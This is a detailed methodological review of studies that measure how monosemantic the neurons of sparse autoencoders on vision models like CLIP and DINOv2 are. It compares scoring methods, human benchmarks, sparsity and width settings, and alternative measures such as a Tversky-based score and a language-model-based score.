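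Using the same K and expansion factor for every SAE makes the comparison consistent, but these settings may suit some models better than others. Reconstruction quality doesn't explain the results, since SigLIP's SAE has the highest R², at 0.90, and ViT-B's has 0.72. The researchers also trained a second SAE for each model and repeated the analysis using only neurons with a close match in it. No model's localizability changed by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed ahead. This tests only the effect of a different random start, so another value of K could still change the order.

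### Confidence, locality and broad categories

People were most confident about DINOv2's neurons, but DINOv2 came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. After seeing a set of images, people can feel sure they know what a neuron means and still be unable to describe it accurately or predict where it responds. Any study that relies on people's impressions, including the comparison of two grids, may have the same problem.

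Locality, or how concentrated a neuron's heatmaps are, was the strongest predictor of a model's scores. Colin and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0 (an even response across the image) to 1 (a response at a single pixel). Models with more concentrated heatmaps scored higher, with correlations of 0.91 for localizability, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement.

It makes sense that a response confined to a beak is easier to interpret than one spread over half the picture, but part of the correlation may come from the method. The same RISE heatmaps are used to measure locality, shown to participants as evidence and used to judge their clicks. A small crop around the peak also captures more of a concentrated response than of a diffuse one, although scoring plausibility on whole images gave similar results. The 2023 study of nine models found no reliable relationship between concentrated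 activation and people's accuracy on individual neurons. Its participants didn't see heatmaps or have to locate anything, so locality may matter mainly when the task involves location.

The other predictor was coarse semantic alignment, which is how closely a model's similarities match people's judgements about very different things, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On the THINGS dataset, its correlations with the three scores were 0.84 or 0.85. On a second dataset, they were between 0.6 and 0.71 and not statistically significant. Agreement with people about fine distinctions, such as the similarity of two butterfly species, didn't predict any of the scores.

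With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be significant. Colin and colleagues report more than 30 correlations between the three scores and various properties of the models, so one or two would probably pass that threshold by chance. Seven did, six of which involve locality or THINGS. The three scores are strongly correlated with each other, so these six results are not independent. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?*, a 2026 workshop paper, uses a more direct design, comparing DINOv2 with a version of the same model aligned with human similarity judgements. It reports a trend towards clearer features in the aligned version.

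The small number of models also limits what can be concluded from the non-significant correlations. Colin and colleagues describe interpretability as largely unrelated to performance because it didn't correlate significantly with any of three benchmarks. However, all six correlations for classifying images and dividing them into labelled regions were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found a correlation of about −0.5 between classification accuracy and MIS across 835 models. Although MIS has its own flaws, the two studies are at least as consistent with a moderate trade-off as with no relationship.

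### What this means for comparing two grids

The flaw in the forced choice doesn't affect Pach and colleagues' study, because their participants saw no weakly activating images and had no new image to eliminate. With uninformative images in both grids, nothing on the screen would depend on the neurons, so people could agree with MS only half the time.

Comparing grids allows a different kind of elimination, in which people reject an obvious jumble and choose the other grid without working out what its images have in common. This is a valid way to judge relative similarity, which is what they were asked to do, but it makes a correct choice weak evidence that they understood the neuron behind the grid they chose.

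Clicking and describing require people to commit to an interpretation. With the grid of birds on branches, people's descriptions would show which part they think the neuron responds to, and their clicks on a new image would test that belief. The two tasks gave similar rankings of the six models, and Colin and colleagues suggest that one task may be enough for comparing models. The tasks are less interchangeable for individual neurons, since people could locate some features but not describe them accurately, and the reverse.

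Both tasks could also work for the CLS-token neurons that make up most of Pach and colleagues' SAEs. Such a neuron gives only one value per image, but that is enough for RISE, which builds its heatmap from how the value changes as parts of the image disappear. Researchers could therefore ask people to locate and describe the neurons in the 1,000 pairs, and check whether people better understand those with a higher MS.

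## Which factors raise monosemanticity: sparsity, width or architecture?

Pach and colleagues conclude that neurons are more monosemantic in sparser and wider SAEs, and that Matryoshka SAEs do better than plain BatchTopK ones. Their tables support the claim about sparsity well, at least by the MonoSemanticity score (MS). Wider SAEs have a higher-scoring best neuron, but their average neuron doesn't score higher. The Matryoshka advantage is small, and most of it disappears when a different reference encoder measures image similarity.

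### Fewer active neurons

Pach and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on the output of CLIP's final projection with four values of K, the average number of active neurons per image. The second column is an estimate of how many of the 50,000 validation images activate the average neuron.

| K | Images per neuron | R² | Average MS | Best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
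| 10 | 640 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 1,300 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 3,300 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

The estimate assumes 768 neurons. The appendix labels this series as factor 16, but its K = 20 row matches the factor-1 SAE on best, worst and average MS and on R².

For a neuron that responds to one concept against a background of unrelated images, as in the earlier example, an MS of 0.07 corresponds to about 27% of its activation on the concept, and 0.37 to about 67%. Lowering K therefore has a large effect on monosemanticity, but it also lowers R² considerably. Going from K = 50 to K = 20 adds 0.09 to the average MS and lowers R² by 8 points. Going from 10 to 1 adds 0.18 and lowers R² by 29 points.

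Some of the gain at K = 1 probably comes from how MS compares images. With one active neuron per image, that neuron has to represent the whole image, so the SAE sorts images into groups. DINOv2 also compares whole images, so such groups score well. With 20 active neurons, one might represent the dog, another the grass and a third the camera angle. The images that activate the grass neuron have different subjects, so that neuron scores low even if it responds only to grass.

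A comparison with a wider SAE supports this explanation. With 12,288 neurons and K = 20, the average neuron is active on about 80 images, nearly as few as with 768 neurons and K = 1. But its average MS is 0.19, about half that of the smaller SAE. Rare activation therefore can't fully explain the high scores at K = 1.

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, also found that a lower K raises MS. In their TopK SAEs with 8,192 neurons, lowering K from 128 to 32 raised the average MS on ImageNet from 0.424 to 0.498 for CLIP, from 0.560 to 0.586 for SigLIP2 (a successor of SigLIP), and from 0.155 to 0.346 for a vision transformer trained on labelled images. They trained each SAE three times, and the averages had a standard deviation of at most 0.003. However, they used each explained model as its own reference encoder, so their scores can't be compared with those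 of Pach and colleagues, and the gain for CLIP can't be compared with the gain for the supervised model.

They also measured class purity, the share of a neuron's active images that come from its most common ImageNet class. For CLIP, it rose from 10% at K = 128 to 22% at K = 32. Much of this rise is arithmetic. The validation set has 50 images per class, so a neuron that is active on 780 images, the average at K = 128, can't have a purity above about 6%. At K = 32 the average is 195 images and the ceiling is 26%. (The measured average can exceed the ceiling because some neurons are active on far fewer images than others.)

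The results of Chiaburu and colleagues seem to contradict this, but they are not evidence against sparsity, because the MS formula they print is the mistaken one from the preprint by Pach and colleagues. That formula lowers a neuron's score for every image on which it is inactive. Chiaburu and colleagues compared three types of SAE, in which about 50%, 20% and 0.8% of the neurons were active per patch, and the sparsest type scored lowest in all nine combinations of explained model and dataset. Raw DINOv2 neurons also scored higher than SAE neurons in the final layer (0.060 against 0.050).

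### The effect of sparsity without extra width

Pach and colleagues found that, at an expansion factor of 1, about 90% of SAE neurons score higher on monosemanticity than the raw neurons. Extra width can't explain this, because at that factor the SAE has the same number of neurons as the layer it is trained on.

The raw neurons all score about 0.0135, the average similarity of random pairs of images. A neuron active on a random selection of images would also score 0.0135 on average, so roughly half of such meaningless neurons would score higher than the raw ones. The 90% figure means that most SAE neurons are active on images that are at least slightly more alike than random ones. The average of 0.16 is more informative, since random selections of 1,300 images would all score very close to 0.0135.

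Being inactive on most images therefore raises a neuron's MS only if the images that do activate it are similar. The SAE may not need to learn anything about concepts to achieve this. CLIP gives similar images similar vectors, so almost any direction with a high enough threshold will select images that have something in common.

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this possibility on models that describe each 10-metre square of land with a vector computed from satellite images. As a control, they froze an SAE's decoder at random directions and trained only the encoder. This SAE's improvement in MS over a uniformly active neuron was 83% to 87% of the trained SAEs' improvement. Its neurons, like those of the trained SAEs, matched far fewer land-cover concepts than the raw coordinates did. Training the decoder mainly improved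 reconstruction, and on one of the two models it cut the unexplained variance to an eighth.

If the same were true of CLIP, most of the gain in MS would come from sparsity and little from finding the right directions. It might be less true of CLIP because random directions cover a high-dimensional space poorly. The other model's vectors have 64 coordinates, and the best match among 1,024 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.4 to a given vector. In CLIP's 768-dimensional embedding space, the best match among 12,288 would typically reach only about 0.14. Both figures are for vectors spread evenly in all directions, which real vectors aren't. Training an SAE on CLIP with a frozen decoder would be an easy way to test this.

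The satellite study also illustrates a weakness of MS, which does not measure how much of a concept a neuron covers. For each of three climate types, Benson and colleagues looked for the vegetation neuron whose 2,000 most active locations were most concentrated in that climate. With the frozen decoder, 98% or 99% of those locations had the right climate, compared with 93% to 96% for the trained SAE. But the frozen decoder's tropical neuron missed the Congo basin entirely. Similarly, a neuron active on 10 of the 50 koala images in ImageNet's validation set, and on nothing else, can have as high an MS as one active on all 50.

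### More neurons

The next table shows what Pach and colleagues found when they widened the Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's final projection and kept K at 20.

| Expansion factor | Neurons | Images per neuron | Average MS | Best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 1,300 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,536 | 650 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 3,072 | 325 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 6,144 | 160 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 12,288 | 80 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
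| 64 | 49,152 | 20 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

As the expansion factor increases, the best neuron's monosemanticity score rises, with small reversals, while the average peaks at a factor of 4 and ends lower than it began. Pach and colleagues note this fall in the overall scores, but add that the number of neurons above any given score keeps growing.

Both can be true because the SAE gains neurons faster than the share of high-scoring ones falls. If the scores in each SAE followed an exponential distribution with the average in the table, which is roughly the right shape, about 4% of neurons (35) would score above 0.5 at a factor of 1, 11% (350) at a factor of 4 and 2% (1,050) at a factor of 64. The widest SAE would have the most high-scoring neurons, but someone picking at random would have to look at nearly 50 neurons to find one. The 1,050 neurons might also represent fewer than 1,050 concepts, since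 several could respond to different subsets of the same kind of image.

A wider SAE would tend to have a higher best score even if width made no difference to the quality of the neurons, because the highest of 49,152 draws is usually higher than the highest of 768. The best of 768 neurons picked at random from the widest SAE would rank about 64th in that SAE on average, so it would be fairer to compare the narrow SAE's best neuron with the wide SAE's 64th best. The perfect scores at an expansion factor of 64 probably come from near-duplicate images.

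The fall in the average is harder to explain. If MS rose only because neurons were active on fewer images, the widest SAE should have the highest average. The SAE may run out of common concepts to represent. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and neurons added after the obvious groups have been covered may respond to small reconstruction errors, which needn't correspond to a recognisable kind of picture. If so, an SAE trained on more varied images could use more neurons before its average fell.

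The peak also depends somewhat on the layer. After layer 22, the Matryoshka average is 0.23 at factors of 4, 8 and 16, and falls to 0.18 at 64.

### Matryoshka against BatchTopK

The table shows how much higher or lower the Matryoshka SAE's figures are than those of the BatchTopK SAE with the same width, again for CLIP's final projection.

| Expansion factor | Average MS, DINOv2 as reference | Average MS, small CLIP as reference | R², in points |
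|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.04 | 0.00 | −3.3 |
| 2 | +0.03 | +0.01 | −3.0 |
| 4 | +0.04 | +0.01 | −3.0 |
| 8 | +0.03 | 0.00 | −2.2 |
| 16 | +0.03 | 0.00 | −1.0 |
| 64 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.9 |

With DINOv2 as the reference encoder, the Matryoshka SAE has a modestly higher MS than the BatchTopK SAE at every width but the largest. That is a reasonable trade for its lower R², since lowering K from 20 to 10 at an expansion factor of 1 raised MS by only 0.03 and reduced R² by 6 points. With the small CLIP as the reference encoder, the advantage is at most 0.01. MS has a narrower range with this encoder, where raw neurons already score 0.48, but that explains only part of the difference. At an expansion factor of 4, the Matryoshka SAE's improvement over raw neurons is about 20% larger than BatchTopK's by the DINOv2 scores, but less than 10% larger by the CLIP scores. The human benchmark gave no clear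 reason to prefer either encoder, so the evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are more monosemantic is weak.

The gain may also come from how a Matryoshka SAE divides its activations among its neurons. The first group has to reconstruct every image alone, so its neurons are probably active often. If the first 192 of 3,072 neurons accounted for half of the 20 activations per image, the average neuron outside that group would be active on about 175 validation images instead of 325. Most neurons would then be more selective, and the few broad ones would hardly lower the average MS. Such an SAE might well be more useful, but its higher MS wouldn't mean clearer concepts at every level.

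Matryoshka SAEs may also be less stable. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained SAEs on DINOv2 several times with different random starts and measured how consistent their directions were between runs. With about 32 active neurons, consistency was 0.67 for Matryoshka, 0.83 for BatchTopK and 0.90 for TopK, while R² was nearly the same for all three.

### Do the nested groups follow a taxonomy?

Pach and colleagues used iNaturalist to test how closely the groups of a Matryoshka SAE match the levels of the biological taxonomy. They averaged the deepest taxonomic level shared by pairs of a neuron's 16 top-activating images, where 1 means that two species share only a kingdom, 2 a phylum, 3 a class, 4 an order and 5 a family.

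| Neurons added | Level they should match | Average shared level | Average MS | Best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | kingdom | 3.33 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 13 | phylum | 2.92 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 53 | class | 3.85 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 290 | order | 3.86 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 1,177 | family | 4.06 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

From the second group on, the groups are in the right order, but their levels don't match. A neuron for a single family would average at least 5, but the last group averages 4.06. The shared level rises by only about one step from the second group to the last, when it would rise by about three if the match were close.

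The method probably makes the early neurons look more specific than they are. A neuron could be active on all plants but most active on sunflowers, and its top 16 images would then suggest a narrow concept. The first group's low MS fits this explanation, because MS also counts weaker activations. But that group has only three neurons, so its average could easily be due to chance.

The study also has no control for how often neurons are active. In any SAE, neurons that respond to few images are likely to respond to species that are more closely related to each other. An ordinary BatchTopK SAE might show much the same trend if its neurons were ranked by how often they are active and split into groups of the same sizes as the Matryoshka groups. That comparison would show whether the Matryoshka loss creates the hierarchy or only orders neurons that would form one anyway.

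### Layers and explained models

Layer depth affects the average monosemanticity score (MS) about as much as any factor except K. The table covers Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP with an expansion factor of 4.

| Vectors from | Average MS, DINOv2 as reference | Average MS, small CLIP as reference | Best neuron, DINOv2 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Layer 17 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
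| Layer 22 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Layer 23 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Final projection | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The average monosemanticity score roughly quadruples between layers 11 and 22 when DINOv2 is the reference encoder, and it also rises when the small CLIP is used instead. Better reconstruction doesn't explain the increase, since layer 11 has the highest R² of the five layers, at 74.5%. The best neuron's score falls over the same range, which is another reason not to judge a layer by its best neuron.

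Chiaburu and colleagues cite Pach and colleagues to support the idea that earlier layers encode more monosemantic concepts, but these averages are higher for later layers. The averages may understate the monosemanticity of earlier layers, because MS uses the reference encoder's final embedding, which mostly reflects a picture's subject. A neuron in the middle of CLIP that responded consistently to stripes or to a bright upper half would still score low, because it would be active on pictures of many subjects. Computing the similarities from a middle layer of the reference encoder would help distinguish such neurons from those with no clear concept.

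The choice of image encoder seems to matter less. Pach and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on the last layers of four encoders. These include AIMv2, which learned to predict image patches and text in sequence, and WebSSL, which learned from web images without text.

| Explained model | Best neuron, factor 1 | Best neuron, factor 4 |
|---|---|---|
| WebSSL | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| CLIP | 0.82 | 0.89 |
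| SigLIP | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| AIMv2 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

In all four models, the best raw neuron scores 0.01, so SAEs help with each model. WebSSL's result suggests that a model doesn't need captions to yield high-scoring neurons. But the best neuron is a poor basis for ranking the models, and AIMv2's low score at a factor of 1 may be chance.

With the small CLIP as reference encoder, CLIP and SigLIP both have an average monosemanticity score of 0.62 in the last layer at a factor of 4. But Colin and colleagues' participants had more trouble locating what SigLIP's neurons respond to than what CLIP's do. Those were patch-token neurons in different SAEs, so the two results don't conflict, but similar average scores don't guarantee that people will find two models equally interpretable.

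### Adding a penalty to a TopK SAE

TopK SAEs replaced the older L1 penalty, which shrinks the activations that the SAE needs for reconstruction. Jacquier and colleagues returned to penalties, proposing two that largely avoid this shrinkage. Both act on the activations before the SAE selects the K largest.

The off-support penalty is the sum of the activations that the SAE is about to discard. The ratio penalty is the sum of all the activations divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It falls when a few neurons account for most of the activity, and it doesn't change if all the activations grow or shrink together. Its square is a rough count of the active neurons. Suppose four neurons compete for two places:

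| Activations before selection | Off-support penalty | Ratio penalty | Ratio squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 1.76 | 3.1 |
| 5, 3, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.37 | 1.9 |
| 7, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.13 | 1.3 |

The off-support penalty has no preference between the last two rows, while the ratio penalty favours the last.

Penalising the activations that the SAE discards makes a neuron less likely to be selected for images that match its concept poorly. A neuron that narrowly misses selection on one unrelated image will be selected on another where other neurons activate less strongly. The penalty lowers these near-miss activations, which ordinary TopK training leaves alone because discarded activations don't affect the reconstruction.

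Both penalties apply only to neurons that the SAE selects for at least one image in the batch. Otherwise, the penalty would keep lowering a neuron that was never selected, with nothing to push it back up. Without this exemption, the off-support penalty raised the number of dead neurons in one CLIP SAE from 25 to 933 out of 8,192.

The next table gives average MS with and without the penalties. The first column of scores shows what halving K achieves instead.

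| Explained model and images | K = 32, no penalty | K = 64, no penalty | K = 64, off-support | K = 64, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.498 | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 |
| CLIP, Open Images | 0.416 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.401 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 0.586 | 0.576 | 0.591 | 0.575 |
| SigLIP2, Open Images | 0.536 | 0.519 | 0.545 | 0.522 |
| Supervised ViT, ImageNet | 0.346 | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 |
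| Supervised ViT, Open Images | 0.189 | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.195 |

In five of the six rows, adding the off-support penalty at K = 64 raises MS more than halving K does. Halving K lowers R² by 3 to 7 points, while the off-support penalty changes it by at most 0.2 points. The ratio penalty has a smaller effect on MS, and none on SigLIP2 with ImageNet, but it raises R² slightly in every row.

The gains are far larger than the variation between training runs. Jacquier and colleagues chose each penalty's weight to maximise MS on validation images, which slightly favours the penalised SAEs. However, they measured the results on separate test images and found improvements over a wide range of weights. An L1 penalty on all the activations reduced R² much more sharply and never raised MS as high.

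A more serious concern is that the explained model is also the reference encoder, so the SAE is judged by similarities in the same space it learned to decompose. Class purity is a check that doesn't depend on embeddings. With the off-support penalty, it rose from 22% to 28% for CLIP at K = 32, and from 24% to 38% for the supervised model.

The penalties could still raise both measures without making concepts clearer. K fixes the total number of activations, but not how they are distributed among neurons. If a penalty made a few neurons active on very many images and the rest on fewer, the average neuron would look more monosemantic. The paper's pictures don't rule this out. In one neuron, MS rose from 0.528 to 0.865 while the concept stayed the same and the weakly activating images became more consistent, as they would if the neuron had simply become active on fewer images. Publishing how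 often each neuron is active, with and without the penalty, would show whether this happened.

The ratio penalty also helps when describing an image with only a few neurons. Jacquier and colleagues trained classifiers that could use only each image's strongest neurons. For CLIP at K = 64, the ratio penalty raised accuracy, averaged over limits from 1 to 32 neurons, from about 60% to 73%. When the classifiers could use 32 neurons, the difference was under one percentage point.

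### Other designs compared by MS

Two other papers from 2026 use MS to support changes for models that combine images and text. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) observes that a concept may have different directions in image and text embeddings. Its SAE keeps the two directions separate, and more of its neurons have high scores for both images and text. The reference encoder was MetaCLIP, a relative of CLIP.

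*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports an MS of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for language in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images. It concludes that monosemantic visual concepts are harder to learn, and proposes penalties that account for how neighbouring patches belong together. The gap is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a score's meaning depends on how similar two random inputs are, which can differ between images and text.

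The same problem affects any comparison of MS between papers. Filus and Pokuciński found that reference encoders whose embeddings all point in similar directions gave higher scores in every setup they tried. Scores are much easier to interpret when a paper also reports the average similarity of random pairs.

### Choosing K and width

For an SAE on CLIP's final layers trained on ImageNet, an expansion factor of 4 is a sensible starting point. Going from 1 to 4 raised the average MS and increased R² from 66.8% to 74.1%, so the only drawback is the extra computation. Going from 4 to 64 added 4 points of R² but cut the average MS by almost half.

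A much wider SAE makes sense for someone looking for a particular rare concept who can ignore most of the neurons. They should leave out neurons that are active on very few images, perhaps fewer than 50, before ranking the rest by MS. Otherwise, the top-ranked neurons may be ones that respond to near-duplicate photographs. They should also test the chosen neurons directly, because Klotz and colleagues found that wide SAEs respond less well to controlled changes in an image.

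The choice of K depends more on what the SAE is for. Pach and colleagues chose 20 as a compromise, and their results give little reason to go below 10, where R² drops steeply and the neurons start to act as labels for whole images. Capturing everything CLIP represents in an image accurately requires a higher K, and adding the off-support penalty could recover some of the lost monosemanticity. So far, the evidence for that penalty comes from TopK SAEs, and nobody has asked people whether the resulting neurons are clearer.

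When comparing two settings, it helps to plot each neuron's MS against the number of images that activate it. If one SAE scores higher only because its neurons activate on fewer images, the two sets of points will lie along the same curve. If its neurons score higher than equally active neurons in the other SAE, the setting has made the images that activate each neuron more similar.

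## Do other automatic measures agree with the score?

In 2026, two research groups compared the MonoSemanticity score (MS) with scores of their own and reached different conclusions. Filus and Pokuciński found that, within most SAEs, their score ranks neurons in much the same order as MS. Chiaburu and colleagues found no agreement between MS and a score based on a language model's predictions. The second result is weak evidence against MS because it compares averages for whole SAEs and relies on a formula that penalises neurons for being inactive. Neither group used the human benchmark that Pach and colleagues released, so we don't know which score best matches human judgement.

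### Changing the reference encoder

MS can also differ depending on the reference encoder. Switching from DINOv2 to a small CLIP raises the average scores considerably. Filus and Pokuciński trace such shifts to anisotropy, the tendency of an encoder's embeddings to point in similar directions. Of the three encoders they compared, CLIP is the most anisotropic and DINOv3 the least.

A shift of this kind is harmless if it leaves the neurons in the same order. Suppose each embedding combines an arrow that all images share with a second arrow, at right angles to the first, that differs between images. If the shared arrow accounts for a fraction c of the embedding's squared length, the similarity of two images is

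s = c + (1 − c)s′

where s′ is the similarity of their second arrows. MS is an average of these similarities, so it shifts in the same way for every neuron and the ranking stays the same. If the second arrows of random images have an average similarity of zero, c is the average similarity of random pairs. Anyone can then undo the shift by calculating (MS − c) / (1 − c).

This simplification fits CLIP fairly well. Filus and Pokuciński found that the direction in which CLIP's embeddings vary most accounts for only 7% of their variance, so no single direction dominates apart from the one the embeddings share.

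The table applies the correction to the average scores that Pach and colleagues report for Matryoshka SAEs with an expansion factor of 4. Here c is set to the average score of the raw neurons because that is close to the average similarity of random pairs.

| Vectors from | Corrected average, DINOv2 as reference | Corrected average, small CLIP as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
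| Layer 17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Layer 22 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Final projection | 0.22 | 0.27 |

For the final projection, the correction shrinks the gap between the two encoders from 0.39 to 0.05, so most of the original gap was a difference in scale. But after layer 11, the corrected CLIP average is still about three times the DINOv2 average, so the encoders' similarity measurements for those neurons' images differ by more than scale. The small CLIP is closely related to the explained model and may group images in some of the same ways.

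Rescaling the scores cannot correct a change in ranking. For example, switching to the small CLIP removes most of the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs over BatchTopK ones. The human benchmark contains clearer examples of ranking changes. For 114 of its pairs, the two neurons' DINOv2-based scores differ by 0.5 to 0.6. People agreed with DINOv2 on 106 of these pairs and with CLIP on 99, so the two encoders must have ranked at least seven pairs differently. The benchmark lists both scores for every neuron, so such reversals are easy to count across all 1,000 pairs.

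Researchers have not settled on one encoder, and Chiaburu and colleagues use a different one for each model they explain. Correcting for the average similarity of random pairs would make scores from different encoders more comparable, but the encoders still would not be interchangeable.

### Counting shared neurons

Filus and Pokuciński designed the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) to avoid reference encoders altogether. The psychologist Amos Tversky described similarity in terms of the features that two things share and the features that only one of them has. In TMS, those features are the SAE's own neurons. The calculation has four steps:

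1. Count a neuron as active on an image if its activation is above its average on the training images.
2. Take the images on which the neuron being scored is active, and draw up to 1,000 random pairs of them.
3. For each pair, divide the number of neurons active on both images by the number active on at least one.
4. Average the results.

In the example below, each neuron is active on three images, and three other neurons are active on each image.

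| Neuron being scored | Other active neurons on image 1 | On image 2 | On image 3 | TMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot | branch, leaves, green | branch, leaves, red | branch, sky, red | 0.51 |
| Mixed | parrot, branch, leaves | cellphone, hand, table | ruler, paper, table | 0.21 |
| Stripes | zebra, grass, legs | shirt, person, indoors | road, car, person | 0.21 |

The first two parrot images share three neurons (parrot, branch and leaves) out of five, which gives 0.6. The other two pairs give 0.33 and 0.6, so the average is 0.51. The mixed neuron scores much lower, as it should. But the stripes neuron gets the same low score even though it represents a single clear concept, because stripes appear in unrelated settings. MS has a similar problem with broad concepts. Filus and Pokuciński expect a "bird wings" neuron to be active along with neurons for beaks and feathers, and they consider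 TMS especially useful for natural images, where concepts often occur together.

Redundant neurons also raise TMS. Suppose an SAE has one parrot neuron, and each parrot photograph also activates one neuron that the others don't. Any two photographs then share one of the three neurons they activate between them. If the SAE instead had five neurons that all fired for every parrot, the photographs would share five of seven, and TMS would more than double, even though the second SAE would use more neurons to describe the same images.

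TMS also has a problem of scale. The neuron being scored is always active on both images, so the overlap can't be zero. The lowest possible overlap is 1/19 (0.053) with 10 active neurons per image and 1/127 (0.008) with 64. Filus and Pokuciński report that TopK SAEs with K = 10 have much higher TMS than those with a larger K, and the higher minimum probably accounts for some of the difference. It isn't negligible, since one of their SAEs with K = 32 has an average TMS of only 0.084.

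### How closely TMS and MS agree

Filus and Pokuciński used Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, to train 18 SAEs on each of three models, one for each combination of SAE type (TopK or BatchTopK), three values of K and three expansion factors. For each SAE, they calculated the rank correlation between its neurons' TMS and MS, with the explained model as the reference encoder. The table shows their correlations averaged over the six SAEs with the same K.

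| Explained model | K = 10 | K = 32 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| BLIP2 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| CLIP | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The correlation is positive in all 54 SAEs and ranges from 0.22 to 0.93. Filus and Pokuciński attribute the weaker agreement for CLIP to its anisotropy, but CLIP is equally anisotropic at every K, and at K = 64 its correlation is as high as DINOv3's. A shift that affects all neurons alike also doesn't change a rank correlation.

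The low CLIP figures may be partly due to poor SAEs. With K = 10, classifiers trained on the CLIP SAEs' activations were 56% to 72% accurate, compared with 90% for a classifier trained on CLIP's own embeddings. The CLIP BatchTopK SAEs also had roughly 40 to 80 active neurons per image at test time instead of 10. That can't be the whole explanation, because the BLIP2 BatchTopK SAEs also had far too many active neurons, and their correlations stayed at about 0.8.

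How MS weights images seems to matter too. Filus and Pokuciński also measured how much the embeddings vary among the images that activate a neuron, and they treat this variance as an independent check on TMS. But the variance is closely related to MS. For embeddings of length 1, it is one minus the squared length of their average, and MS is approximately the squared length of an activation-weighted average. For CLIP's TopK SAEs with K = 10, TMS has a correlation of −0.74 to −0.81 with the variance, but only 0.47 to 0.54 with MS. Both comparisons use CLIP's embeddings, so the choice of encoder can't explain the gap. The most likely cause is that MS weights images by activation, while TMS and the variance count all active images equally.

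Filus and Pokuciński also show neurons that the two scores rank differently. One DINOv3 neuron responds to islands and musical instruments, and another to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. TMS ranks the first higher, at 0.12 against 0.05, while MS gives both about 0.3 and ranks the second higher. Most people would probably agree with the TMS ranking, but the researchers picked these examples to show where MS goes wrong.

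### Deleting neurons

A score could also be useful for predicting the effect of removing neurons. Filus and Pokuciński trained a linear classifier on each SAE's activations, set the neurons with the largest weights for a class to zero, and measured how far the accuracy for that class fell. They correlated this drop with the average TMS and average MS of the 18 SAEs for each model.

| Neurons removed | DINOv3, TMS / MS | CLIP, TMS / MS | BLIP2, TMS / MS |
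|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.86 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.16 / 0.00 | 0.73 / 0.58 |

Both scores predict the effect of removing a few neurons. TMS predicts this effect better for CLIP and MS for DINOv3, while the results for BLIP2 are mixed. Each correlation uses only 18 SAEs, so most of these differences could easily be due to chance.

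The high correlations may also be a side effect of K. When K is low, few neurons are active, so each one carries more of the information about an image and removing it does more damage. A low K also tends to raise MS and TMS. A stronger test would remove high-scoring and low-scoring neurons from the same SAE and compare the damage.

Filus and Pokuciński did not test TMS against human judgement, and the released benchmark doesn't contain enough data to do so. Computing TMS requires knowing every neuron that is active on an image, but the benchmark gives activations only for the neurons in its 1,000 pairs, at most 2,000 neurons from four sources. If each source contributed equally, the benchmark would cover about 500 of the 3,072 neurons in each CLIP SAE, or about 3 of the 20 active on a typical image. Researchers would have to run the original SAEs on ImageNet again. They could then check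 which score people agree with more often on the pairs that TMS and MS rank differently.

### Having a language model predict activations

Chiaburu and colleagues take a different approach, which they adapted from research on language models. If a neuron has a clear concept, a description of that concept should be enough to predict where the neuron will be active. Their autointerpretability score (AIS) measures how well a language model can do this, starting from the caption-based method they use to name neurons:

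1. Divide each image into a grid of 16 squares, and have LLaVA describe the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
2. Choose the 10 images that activate the neuron most. Give Gemma, a language model from Google, the captions for five of them along with the neuron's activation on each square, rescaled to between 0 and 10. Ask it to state the common concept in one sentence.
3. Give Gemma this sentence and the captions for the other five images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation on all 160 squares.
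4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A perfect prediction gives 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations give about 0. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the average AIS of one SAE fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe.

AIS doesn't require the images to look alike overall. A stripes neuron could score high, because the captions for a zebra, a shirt and a pedestrian crossing might all mention stripes. But a neuron for cellphones and rulers could also score high if Gemma named both in its description, although Gemma is instructed to name a single concept.

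An incomplete description can also score well. In one published example, Gemma described a neuron as responding to green vegetation, and its predictions scored 0.76. But among the squares Gemma was given, one showing blue sky and clouds had an activation of 6, while a grassy field had 5. The neuron may respond more generally to the outdoor backgrounds of bird photographs.

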